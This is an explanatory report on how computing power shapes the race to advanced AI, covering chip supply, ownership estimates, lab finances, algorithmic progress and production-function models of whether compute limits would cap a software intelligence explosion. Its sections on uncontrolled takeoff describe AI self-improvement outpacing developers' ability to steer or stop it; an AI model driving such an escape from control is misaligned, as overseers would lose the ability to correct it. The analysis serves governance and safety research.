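# State-scale computing power and the prevention of a race to uncontrolled AI

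## Computing power, takeoff and racing: the basic ideas

Computing power, or compute for short, is the capacity to do calculations. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) need it to build and run their systems. The most capable systems need so much compute that its cost is becoming comparable to that of the largest national programmes in history, such as the United States' Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and its Apollo programme, which landed people on the Moon. Few companies and even fewer states can pay for that much. Researchers and officials have therefore asked whether control over compute could keep developers from racing one another, with too little care for safety, toward AI that nobody can control.

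### Chips, data centres and the units of compute

Modern AI requires an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, most of which can be done in parallel because the calculations don't depend on each other's results. AI chips are processors specialised for this parallel work, which makes them far more effective for AI than ordinary processors, according to *Compute Forecast*, the hardware supplement to AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, and Google and Amazon design their own. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, and many of the public figures on compute come from its estimates. Its *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that a chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and that one company in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them.

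A data centre houses the chips and their network, power supply and cooling. In mid-2026 the largest known AI data centre was the New Carlisle site of Amazon and the AI developer Anthropic. Epoch AI put its power capacity at about 1.1 gigawatts, roughly a fifth of New York City's average electricity use, and its capital cost at $35 billion. SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Tennessee, has since overtaken it.

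These chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training produces a model, which is essentially a very long list of numbers. The training program gives the model a piece of data, typically text, compares its prediction of what comes next with what actually does, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve its predictions. It repeats this over a vast body of text. Inference is running the finished model to do work, such as producing a chatbot's answers.

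A single training run occupies many thousands of chips, while one copy of the finished model needs perhaps a few dozen. But popular models serve millions of people, so running them (inference) takes more computing power in total than training. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) collects companies' own estimates of inference's share from around 2021, which range from 60 per cent of the energy Google used for machine learning to 90 per cent of the AI workload at Amazon's cloud business. Large data centres can often handle both training and inference, so a developer with enough compute to train a leading model usually has enough to run a great many copies of it afterwards.

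The unit for all this is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a single multiplication. The size of a training run is its total FLOP. The speed of a chip is something else, the FLOP it can do per second (FLOP/s), and newcomers often confuse the two. A simple product connects them:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s of each chip × seconds of running × utilisation

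Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) assumes 40 per cent. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Developers seldom publish such numbers, so a larger run may well exist. Grok 4's run used about 24 times as much computation as that of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and which took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40 per cent utilisation, one H100 would take about 40,000 years to train Grok 4, and 100,000 of them would take nearly five months.

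Developers can predict fairly well what they will get for their money. Researchers have found "scaling laws", regular curves along which a model's error on its training task falls as compute, data and model size grow together. The curves predict particular skills less reliably, since these can appear suddenly. Even so, developers have trusted the curves enough to keep increasing the compute behind leading systems. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a 2024 summary of the Sastry paper by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, puts the increase at a factor of 350 million in thirteen years.

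Companies own different kinds of chips, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI, in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. New Carlisle has about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

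Counting computing power in H100-equivalents is convenient, but it leaves out memory and the links between chips, which also limit how fast a model runs. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold. A count of H100-equivalents would have left out much of that growth.

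A FLOP count also misses improvements in algorithms. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, so a developer that finds a way to reach the same result with a third of the operations triples its effective compute without buying any chips. Grok 4 may show the opposite case, in which weaker algorithms hold back a larger model. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the news site Transformer, reported that assessors did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and that some observers suspect xAI lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements. This is only a suspicion, but it is a reason to be careful about inferring capability from a FLOP count alone.

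### Takeoff and racing

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round of research better or faster. Researchers already use AI for part of this work. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, OpenAI's researchers have recently doubled their use of coding agents about every month, measured at list prices. This figure measures how much they use the tools, not how much sooner the next model will arrive as a result.

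An uncontrolled takeoff is a rise in AI capability so fast that developers and governments can no longer steer or stop it. Whether self-improvement would lead there depends largely on how long each round takes compared with the one before. Suppose that a first doubling of capability takes twelve months, the next six, the next three, and so on. The whole series then fits inside two years, and the last doublings go by in days. If instead each doubling is harder than the last and takes fourteen months, then seventeen, capability still grows, but people have time to look at each new system before its successor exists. (No real process would follow the shrinking series to its end, since something would run short.)

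Researchers disagree about whether such a takeoff is near, or even possible. Those who expect one argue that a developer could run thousands of copies of its best model, each doing research day and night. Sceptics answer that experiments need chips and time however clever the researcher, and that good ideas get harder to find. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of what a government-backed effort would involve, reports that private laboratories in the United States believe they are close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It concludes that they could be right. The laboratories know their own systems best, but they also raise money on this expectation, so their confidence should not settle the matter.

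Competition makes the possibility more worrying. Here, a "race" means competition in which a developer gains speed by taking fewer safety precautions. For example, a company might have a new model and a three-month lead, meaning that its closest rival needs three months to match the company's current capability. Its safety staff want four months of testing before they let the model do research on its own successor. The company may fall behind if it waits, but skipping part of the testing to stay ahead increases the risk of disaster. The rival faces the same choice. Neither company would bear all the harm from a disaster caused by its haste, because much of that harm would fall on people who work for neither.

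### What counts as state-scale

"State-scale" compute costs about as much per year as the largest national programmes, roughly 0.4 to 0.8 per cent of US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. Berg and Ho put the Manhattan Project's peak at 0.4 per cent of GDP, equivalent to about $122 billion a year in the 2025 economy, and NASA's at the height of Apollo at 0.8 per cent, or about $244 billion.

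The upper figure of 0.8 per cent should be treated with some caution. Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a comparison for the US Congress, gives 0.4 per cent for both programmes. Part of the difference arises because Berg and Ho count the whole of NASA, while Apollo received $3.0 billion of the agency's $4.5 billion in its peak year of 1966. Two thirds of 0.8 per cent is still about 0.53 per cent, so this explains only some of the gap, and the range is best read as an order of magnitude.

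Old projects also look bigger when measured as a share of GDP than in dollars. Stine puts the cost of the entire Manhattan Project, over five years, at $22 billion in 2008 dollars. Adjusted for inflation since then, that is close to the capital cost of the single data centre at New Carlisle. The project was state-scale because it took up a large share of what was then a smaller economy.

Measured by share of GDP, the American AI industry as a whole has already reached state scale. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, estimates that spending on AI-related data centres, hardware and networks was about 0.8 per cent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026. The estimate is somewhat uncertain because Epoch AI, where she works, extends the 2015–2022 trend in spending on computers and attributes everything above the line to AI. The spending is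 also split among many companies, and much of it pays for inference. No single developer controls the total, as a national project that pooled it would.

If current trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer in 2030 will have two million chips, need 9 gigawatts of power and cost $200 billion in hardware alone, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

### Why compute is easier to control than data or algorithms

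AI development needs compute, data, algorithms, and people who know how to use them. A government that wanted to limit it could try to act on any of these. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the most promising target, for four reasons.

Compute for large-scale training can be detected because it requires thousands of specialised chips, with power lines and cooling to match. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Epoch AI, an outside group with no official authority, was able to estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2. But finding a data centre is easier than learning what its chips are calculating, and an operator could build one underground to make it harder to find.

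Computing power can also be withheld, since chips are physical objects and their owner can refuse to let others use them. In October 2022 the US government barred the sale of the most relevant AI chips to Chinese organisations. Its attempt in the 1970s to restrict RSA, an encryption algorithm, had failed because anyone who read the paper knew the algorithm.

Anyone with access to computing hardware can count it and look up its speed, but nobody could tally research talent this way. In *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, Epoch AI added up the world's AI chips and found more than 15 million H100-equivalents, a total that has grown since.

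Finally, the supply is concentrated, because a few firms control production steps that others cannot quickly take over. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML builds these machines.

Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties and give no other input to training a single "high". They also set out the limits of their case. Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of capability with fewer chips each year, so a control that works on today's leading models will gradually stop working on models of the same ability. Meanwhile, the leading models keep getting more capable, and the compute they need still grows. Some dangerous systems may never need much compute. Heim and colleagues point to AlphaFold 2, which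 outdid human experts at predicting the shapes of proteins after a training run of fewer than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. AlphaFold 2 is benign, but a harmful specialised model could take just as little compute to train.

Sastry and colleagues give a graver warning about power. Anyone who can monitor, allocate or switch off compute has power over an increasingly important economic and political resource. Governments could use that power to infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian rule, and companies could capture the regulators and turn the rules against competitors. Heim and colleagues even write in their summary of the paper that "some things are better ungoverned". Several of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, which has an obvious stake in who gets compute, and Heim and colleagues call suspicion on this account healthy.

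### Fewer racers, larger prize

Concentrated computing power can worsen a race, but it can also make one easier to prevent. If only a few developers can afford a leading training run, only those few can race. They can watch one another more easily than thirty could, and a government or treaty has fewer parties to bind. A front-runner with a large enough lead might also feel able to give up some of it to work on safety.

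But states may want superintelligence all the more because few of them can build it. *America's Superintelligence Project* describes it as a possible "unmatched strategic advantage" for whoever builds and controls it. In November 2024 the top recommendation of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project for "racing to" AI with general human ability. In *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the White House sets out its aim of American dominance in AI and asks whether the technology could bring a second "Great Divergence", like the earlier one between the countries that industrialised early and the rest. A government that expects to fall behind in such a divergence has a strong reason to act.

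The export controls of 2022 were an early example of this. China responded with its own restrictions on raw materials for chipmaking, and Chinese firms reportedly stockpiled equipment before further controls arrived. Some analysts concluded that the controls had sped up China's effort to make its own chips. Others replied, according to Sastry and colleagues, that the effort had begun long before. The disagreement is hard to resolve because nobody can observe what China would have done without the controls.

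Concentrating computing power can reduce the number of competitors in the race, but it can also make winning more valuable and alarm those left behind. The central questions are which effects would be stronger and whether developers and governments can arrange control of computing power so that it slows the race.

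## How compute and money decide who can get there first

The number of developers that could build the most advanced AI depends on a feedback loop between money and chips. Capital buys chips and the electricity to run them. Researchers use the chips to run experiments and train better models, which earn more revenue, and that revenue attracts more capital. A company that falls behind at one step has less to spend at the next, so the field tends to narrow. The field looks narrower or wider depending on whether one counts the companies that own the chips, the laboratories that use them or the firms that make them.

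### From capital to chips and back

The biggest buyers of AI chips are the "hyperscalers", the companies with the largest fleets of data centres. Four of them, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, plan capital spending of $720–740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They spent more than $210 billion between July and September, 84 per cent more than in the same months of 2025. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting, gives $207 billion for the quarter. Most of the difference is in the figure for Amazon, where Fitzgerald also counts finance leases.

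Amazon's planned capital spending for the year is about $220 billion, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). A project matching the Manhattan Project's peak share of the economy would cost $122 billion a year today, by Berg and Ho's estimate. The comparison overstates Amazon's AI effort, because a large minority of the company's capital spending goes on warehouses and other retail infrastructure, according to Epoch AI. None of the hyperscalers reports its AI spending separately.

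Even these companies are running short of spare cash. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, was $62 billion over the twelve months to September, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. The four companies and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, which also gives Bank of America's estimate that hyperscalers could invest as much as $1.16 trillion in 2027. Few companies could borrow on this scale. Investors may yet stop lending. Alphabet, Google's parent, lost about $500 billion of market value in a day after its October results, though shareholders were also worried about slow growth in its search business.

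OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips, so for them the loop starts with paying a cloud company. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). This demand affects everyone else who rents chips. Hourly GPU rental prices rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) identifies OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause.

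Laboratories use most of their computing power for work that never appears in a released model. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to the prospectus it filed that October for a public sale of shares. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that at least 66 per cent of this went to training, research and the company's own use of its models, and at most 27 per cent to serving customers.

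A large fleet helps most with testing whether an idea still works in a large model. With a million H100-equivalents, a laboratory could do dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. Researchers with a few thousand chips have to guess from small models.

Anthropic's revenue has followed, rising from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first six months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Each dollar the company spent on compute brought in $0.40 of revenue in early 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator thezvi, puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45 per cent in three months. It calls this a slowdown and attributes it largely to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with OpenAI's. This is one observer's reading, but it suggests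 that customers move quickly when the ranking of models changes.

Investors then pay for the next round. According to thezvi, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion of it. The share sale, planned for November 2026, could bring in up to $100 billion more, at a valuation that press reports put between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion.

Anthropic has committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and computing capacity, though estimates of the total differ. Tom's Hardware adds up the contracts to roughly $800 billion, while *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives $441 billion. The five largest contracts would cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything, but Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate is about $67 billion a year. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026)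 points out that Anthropic is bound by these contracts while its customers can leave at any time. Five customers supply about a quarter of its revenue. A developer in this position has to keep growing to pay for chips it has already ordered.

### Who owns the chips

Ownership is the most concentrated part of the picture that outsiders can measure. In its latest edition, Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had about 25 per cent, the equivalent of some 5 million H100s. It is also the least dependent on Nvidia, since around three quarters of its compute comes from its own TPU chips, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*

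No company publishes a full list of its chips, so Epoch AI estimates who owns them from sales. It divides chip designers' reported revenue by estimated average prices to get the number of chips sold, then splits the chips among buyers. Nvidia has disclosed that its top four or five customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts have estimated how much of that half comes from each. Epoch AI attributes about 21 per cent of Nvidia's 2025 data-centre sales to Microsoft, 13 per cent to Meta, and 9 per cent each to Amazon and Google. As a check, it compares the implied purchases with each company's capital spending. It counts the chips that Google and Amazon have designed for themselves as theirs, and every Huawei chip as Chinese.

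Because each of these inputs is uncertain, Epoch AI repeats the calculation many times with values drawn from plausible ranges. It reports the median and the range that contains the middle 90 per cent of results, which for Google's TPUs is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's estimates of the five companies' share of the world's compute differ slightly. An April 2026 newsletter put it at about two thirds, up from about 60 per cent, while the announcement of the full dataset that month put it at over 70 per cent. The underlying sales data also change as companies disclose more. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon published its own numbers. Both publications show a rise since 2024, which looks more certain than the exact share.

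Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That is less than any one of the leading American hyperscalers owned, and the Chinese share has been falling. The figure excludes chips smuggled past US export controls and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggled chips probably wouldn't add much. Epoch AI cites an estimate that more than 100,000 Nvidia chips were smuggled in 2024, which would be about half a per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

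Other sources give China a larger share because they measure different things. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* put it at about 15 per cent in 2025, counting the performance of known AI supercomputers located in China, whoever owned them. AI 2027's compute supplement estimated that China *used* 14 per cent at the end of 2024, assuming that half the compute in countries outside the United States and China, much of it in Malaysia and Singapore, served Chinese users or had been smuggled to them.

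### Who uses them, and on whose terms

The companies that own the most chips aren't always the ones building the most advanced models. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle rent out much of what they own, and Google and Meta use a large part of theirs to choose advertisements and posts. Epoch AI's estimates of what the five best-equipped laboratories used at the end of 2025 show a closer contest than the figures for ownership:

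| Laboratory | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute was roughly 10 to 15 per cent. The estimate is a range partly because nobody knows how many of the chips sold by then were running. Suppliers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. The five laboratories together probably used less than half of the total.

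The evidence is best for OpenAI, which disclosed that its data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses these figures to estimate how many chips OpenAI has. It assumes that OpenAI's purchases each year matched the mix of chips Nvidia was selling, and divides the added power by what each type of chip draws when installed in a server. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, which is close to the power-based estimate.

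The estimate for Anthropic is less certain because it rests mainly on a memo OpenAI wrote for its own investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's. OpenAI, as a rival, has reasons to distort this figure, and Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was only about 42 per cent of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year could explain the gap between Anthropic's share of capacity and its share of spending. For Google DeepMind and Meta, Epoch AI has to estimate how much of the parent company's computing capacity goes to the laboratory, so their ranges are wide.

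OpenAI and Anthropic owned almost none of the hardware in the table, and the companies they rented from have their own interests. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and they also sell it computing power, resell its Claude models and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*. In 2026 Anthropic also rented all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 from xAI, another direct competitor, for up to $15 billion a year.

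A company that rents computing power to an AI laboratory cannot take over the laboratory's research, but it can decide who gets its next data centre. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it could not quickly replace a large supplier that chose to keep its chips for its own models. Laboratories also do not control all the compute that runs their models. Microsoft serves OpenAI's models to its own customers on its own machines, perhaps adding a quarter to the compute in OpenAI's row of the table. OpenAI probably cannot move those machines to research.

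Laboratories that rent computing power can protect themselves from dependence on one supplier. OpenAI now rents from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon and Google, and Anthropic runs its models on four makes of chip. Amazon also needs Anthropic, which used more than half of the Trainium2 capacity Amazon had deployed, according to a rough check by Epoch AI. Investing in a laboratory does not necessarily bring votes, either. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's founders will keep control of the company through a special share, however much stock outsiders buy.

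This division between owners and users is useful to a government because rules that bind a handful of cloud companies would also reach laboratories that own no data centres. The same rules would not automatically reach SpaceXAI or the laboratories inside Google and Meta, which work mostly on machines owned by their own corporate group.

### The firms that make the chips

Even fewer firms operate further up the supply chain. The shares in this table come from AI 2027's compute supplement of April 2025 and may have changed since.

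| Stage | What happens | Firms that matter |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Machines print the circuits with extreme ultraviolet light | ASML alone |
| Fabrication | A factory turns silicon wafers into processors | TSMC, with about 90 per cent |
| Advanced packaging | A factory joins processors to memory | Mainly TSMC |
| High-bandwidth memory | Stacked chips feed data to the processor | SK Hynix, with about 60 per cent, then Samsung and Micron |
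| Chip design | Engineers lay out the processor | Nvidia, with about 60 per cent of AI compute in 2023 and 2024, then Google, Amazon and AMD, with Huawei and Cambricon in China |

A production stage can have only one supplier without being the bottleneck. In 2023, AI chips took up at most 3 per cent of TSMC's most advanced production lines, so the company could make far more AI chips by making fewer processors for phones and other products. AI 2027 expected packaging and memory to limit production until 2027. It assumed that manufacturers would double their raw packaging and memory capacity every year, divided that growth by 1.2 because the parts were getting harder to make, and concluded that chip production could grow about 1.65-fold a year.

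ASML's monopoly gives the Dutch government, and any ally that can persuade it, a way to deny advanced chips to a whole country. A shortage of memory or packaging, by contrast, also affects allied countries. During a shortage, a laboratory that secures more chips leaves fewer for its rivals, and companies that can pay years ahead have the advantage. Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026.

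The chip designers also help finance their customers. Meta plans to raise $95 billion with backing from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, according to Finance.ua. Such deals keep orders coming, but they mean that a fall in demand for AI would hurt both buyers and suppliers.

### Why the largest fleet does not always win

Better algorithms can make up for having less compute, but researchers disagree about how fast algorithms improve. The usual measure is the factor by which the compute needed for a given result falls each year.

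*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy had halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain in efficiency each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and other researchers, 2025) put many different tests on a common scale and estimated a yearly gain of about sixfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) estimated a yearly gain of 16 to 60 times.

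These numbers conflict less than they appear to, because they measure different things. A model learns to predict text mostly in the first and longest phase of training. Test scores also reflect the later phases, in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions, and which have produced much of the recent progress. Scher looked at how little compute a developer needs to match a level that somebody else has already reached. A developer who is catching up knows that the goal is attainable and can often train on the outputs of stronger models. It may also tune its model to the tests, which would make its progress look faster than it is. The high figures therefore apply to followers and would overstate how quickly a leader can reach new levels of capability.

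If the compute needed falls by a factor *r* each year, the time until a given capability costs a tenth as much is:

years = log 10 ÷ log *r*

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a tenfold reduction takes about 25 months. It takes 15 months at a factor of six, 10 months at sixteen and less than 7 months at sixty. On any of these estimates, a capability that only a few companies can afford to develop today will be within reach of many more in a couple of years.

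OpenAI's models show more clearly than Grok 4 that a larger training run does not always produce a better model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. GPT-5 was nevertheless more capable. OpenAI had found that it could improve a model with less compute by giving it extra training in reasoning than by making it larger. But it still needed chips. Its total compute more than quadrupled during 2025, and finding the better method took experiments that neither model's training total includes.

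The lag of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is another check on how much a large fleet is worth. Since January 2026 they have trailed the best closed models by about four months on average, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), based on an index that combines many tests into one score. The gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Tests may understate the gap, since a model can do well on them and still be less reliable in long, unfamiliar work.

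Even so, four months of better algorithms can't make up for a large disadvantage in compute. They reduce the compute needed by a factor of only 1.4 if progress is threefold a year, and by almost 4 if it is sixtyfold. An open-weight developer with a greater disadvantage must be making up the difference in some other way, perhaps by learning from the leaders' outputs or by putting more of its chips into a single model. Compute therefore seems to matter more for reaching a capability first than for reaching it at all. How much being first helps a leader depends on what it can do in the few months before others catch up.

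### AI 2027's forecast against the record

In April 2025, AI 2027's supplement forecast how fast the leading company's compute would grow until the end of 2027. It multiplied two rates:

2.25 (growth of the world's stock) × 1.5 (growth of the leading company's share) ≈ 3.4 times a year

Over three years this comes to a factor of about 40. The 2.25 comes from multiplying the growth in chip production, 1.65, by an expected yearly gain in chip efficiency of 1.35. The rising share comes from a judgement that OpenAI, taken as the likely leader for illustration, would go from 5 per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2024 to 20 per cent three years later.

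In 2025, the first full year of AI 2027's forecast, the leader's computing power came close to the predicted level, but the world's supply grew faster than predicted. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled that year, whereas AI 2027 had it roughly doubling, from 8.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 18 million at the end of 2025. Part of the difference comes from the starting point, because Epoch AI's figures imply fewer than 7 million at the end of 2024. Its count for the end of 2025 is about 20 million, close to the forecast.

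Epoch AI's two methods give different estimates of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2024, and so different growth rates for 2025. The estimate from electricity figures is 384,000 H100-equivalents, which implies 4.5-fold growth during 2025. The estimate from the cloud bill is 506,000, which implies 3.2-fold growth. The forecast of 3.4-fold growth falls between the two. Because the world's stock of compute grew threefold, these estimates imply that OpenAI's share grew by a factor of 1.1 to 1.5. The forecast of 1.5 for growth in that share is therefore at the top of the range the evidence supports.

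So far, 2026 has exceeded the supplement's financial forecasts. It forecast $600 billion in total spending on AI data centres for the year, and four companies alone now plan to spend at least $720 billion, though not all of that is for AI. It also predicted that the leading AI company would be earning at a yearly rate of $50 billion by the end of 2026. Anthropic, which was probably third in compute at the start of the year, passed that rate in the third quarter.

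The rising share cannot continue for long, because no company can use more than all the chips there are. Epoch AI illustrates this with OpenAI and Anthropic together, starting from a 20 per cent share. If their compute grows fourfold a year and the world's threefold, then after *t* years their share is:

20 per cent × (4 ÷ 3)^*t*

It reaches 40 per cent in about two and a half years and 80 per cent within five. After that, the two could grow only as fast as the chip industry does. Even with chips improving each year, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year to keep up fourfold growth, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Otherwise, the leading laboratories' compute would grow more slowly than it has since 2023, though it would still grow for some years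 because new chips add to the old ones even when spending is flat.

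## Whether scarce compute would slow AI that improves itself

Limits on chips can prevent an uncontrolled takeoff only if a takeoff needs more chips than developers already have. Sceptics think it does, because even automated researchers would have to test their ideas on chips. If experiments limit the pace of research, then in a laboratory with a million automated researchers and a fixed stock of chips, most of the researchers would be waiting to run experiments. But if they can learn enough from fewer or smaller experiments, capability could rise very fast on hardware that is already running. Researchers call such a rise, driven by better algorithms alone, a "software intelligence explosion".

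### How well labour replaces chips

Economists use a production function to describe how inputs combine. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, applies a standard one to AI research:

Y = (a·K^r + (1 − a)·L^r)^(1/r)

K is compute, L is research labour (human or automated), and Y is research output, meaning the pace at which algorithms improve. Each equals 1 today, so Y = 4 would mean progress at four times today's pace. The weight a lies between 0 and 1 and is larger the more compute matters.

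The exponent r measures how easily one input replaces the other. At r = 1 the inputs add up, and enough extra labour can replace any number of chips. At r = 0 the formula becomes K^a × L^(1 − a). More labour still raises output without limit, but with a = 0.5 and compute fixed, doubling output takes four times the labour. When r is negative, neither input can fully make up for a lack of the other, so fixed compute caps output however much labour a laboratory adds.

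To find the ceiling, hold K at 1 and let L grow without limit. With r below zero, L^r shrinks toward nothing (a million to the power −0.5 is one thousandth), so the labour term disappears and leaves:

maximum Y = a^(1/r)

With a = 0.5 and r = −0.5, this is 0.5^(−2), or 4. At r = −0.2 it is 0.5^(−5), or 32. The ceiling passes 1,000 at r = −0.1 and vanishes as r approaches 0. The same formula gives the pace of progress for smaller increases in labour:

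| Research labour | r = −0.5 | r = −0.2 | r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times today's | 3.3 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 3.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 million times | 4.0 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Without limit | 4 | 32 | no ceiling |

When r is negative, the ceiling is proportional to K, so a government that halves a laboratory's chips also halves the fastest pace the laboratory can ever reach. At r = 0 and a = 0.5, the same cut lowers output by only about 30 per cent, and the laboratory can make up the loss by doubling its automated staff.

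Even a low limit on the speedup would allow rapid change. At four times today's pace, a year's worth of algorithmic progress would take three months. Progress would then slow, because ideas get harder to find and the laboratory could not run more experiments to compensate.

The ceiling also depends heavily on a, which Davidson sets at 0.5 for convenience. If a laboratory divides its research budget to get the most for its money, a equals compute's share of that budget. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training models. That would put a near two thirds and lower the ceilings to 2.25 at r = −0.5 and 7.6 at r = −0.2.

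### What budgets and past inventions reveal

According to Forethought, estimates of r from other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between 2 and 100 times today's pace. Researchers at Epoch AI used a figure for American manufacturing, equivalent to an r of about −0.4, to argue that a software-only takeoff would stall before efficiency had improved tenfold. But the manufacturing figure may not apply well to AI laboratories.

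For *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. During this period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can easily replace people with chips should have responded by buying far more compute per employee, while one that needs the two in fixed proportion should not. The size of the response gives the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − r). There is a ceiling if this value is below 1 and none if it is above 1.

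When Whitfill and Wu measured compute in plain operations, they estimated an elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers of 2.58, which implies that each could easily replace the other. But leading models keep growing, and useful experiments may have to grow with them. When Whitfill and Wu instead counted how many near-frontier experiments the compute could run, the elasticity was −0.10. Theory rules out a negative value, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

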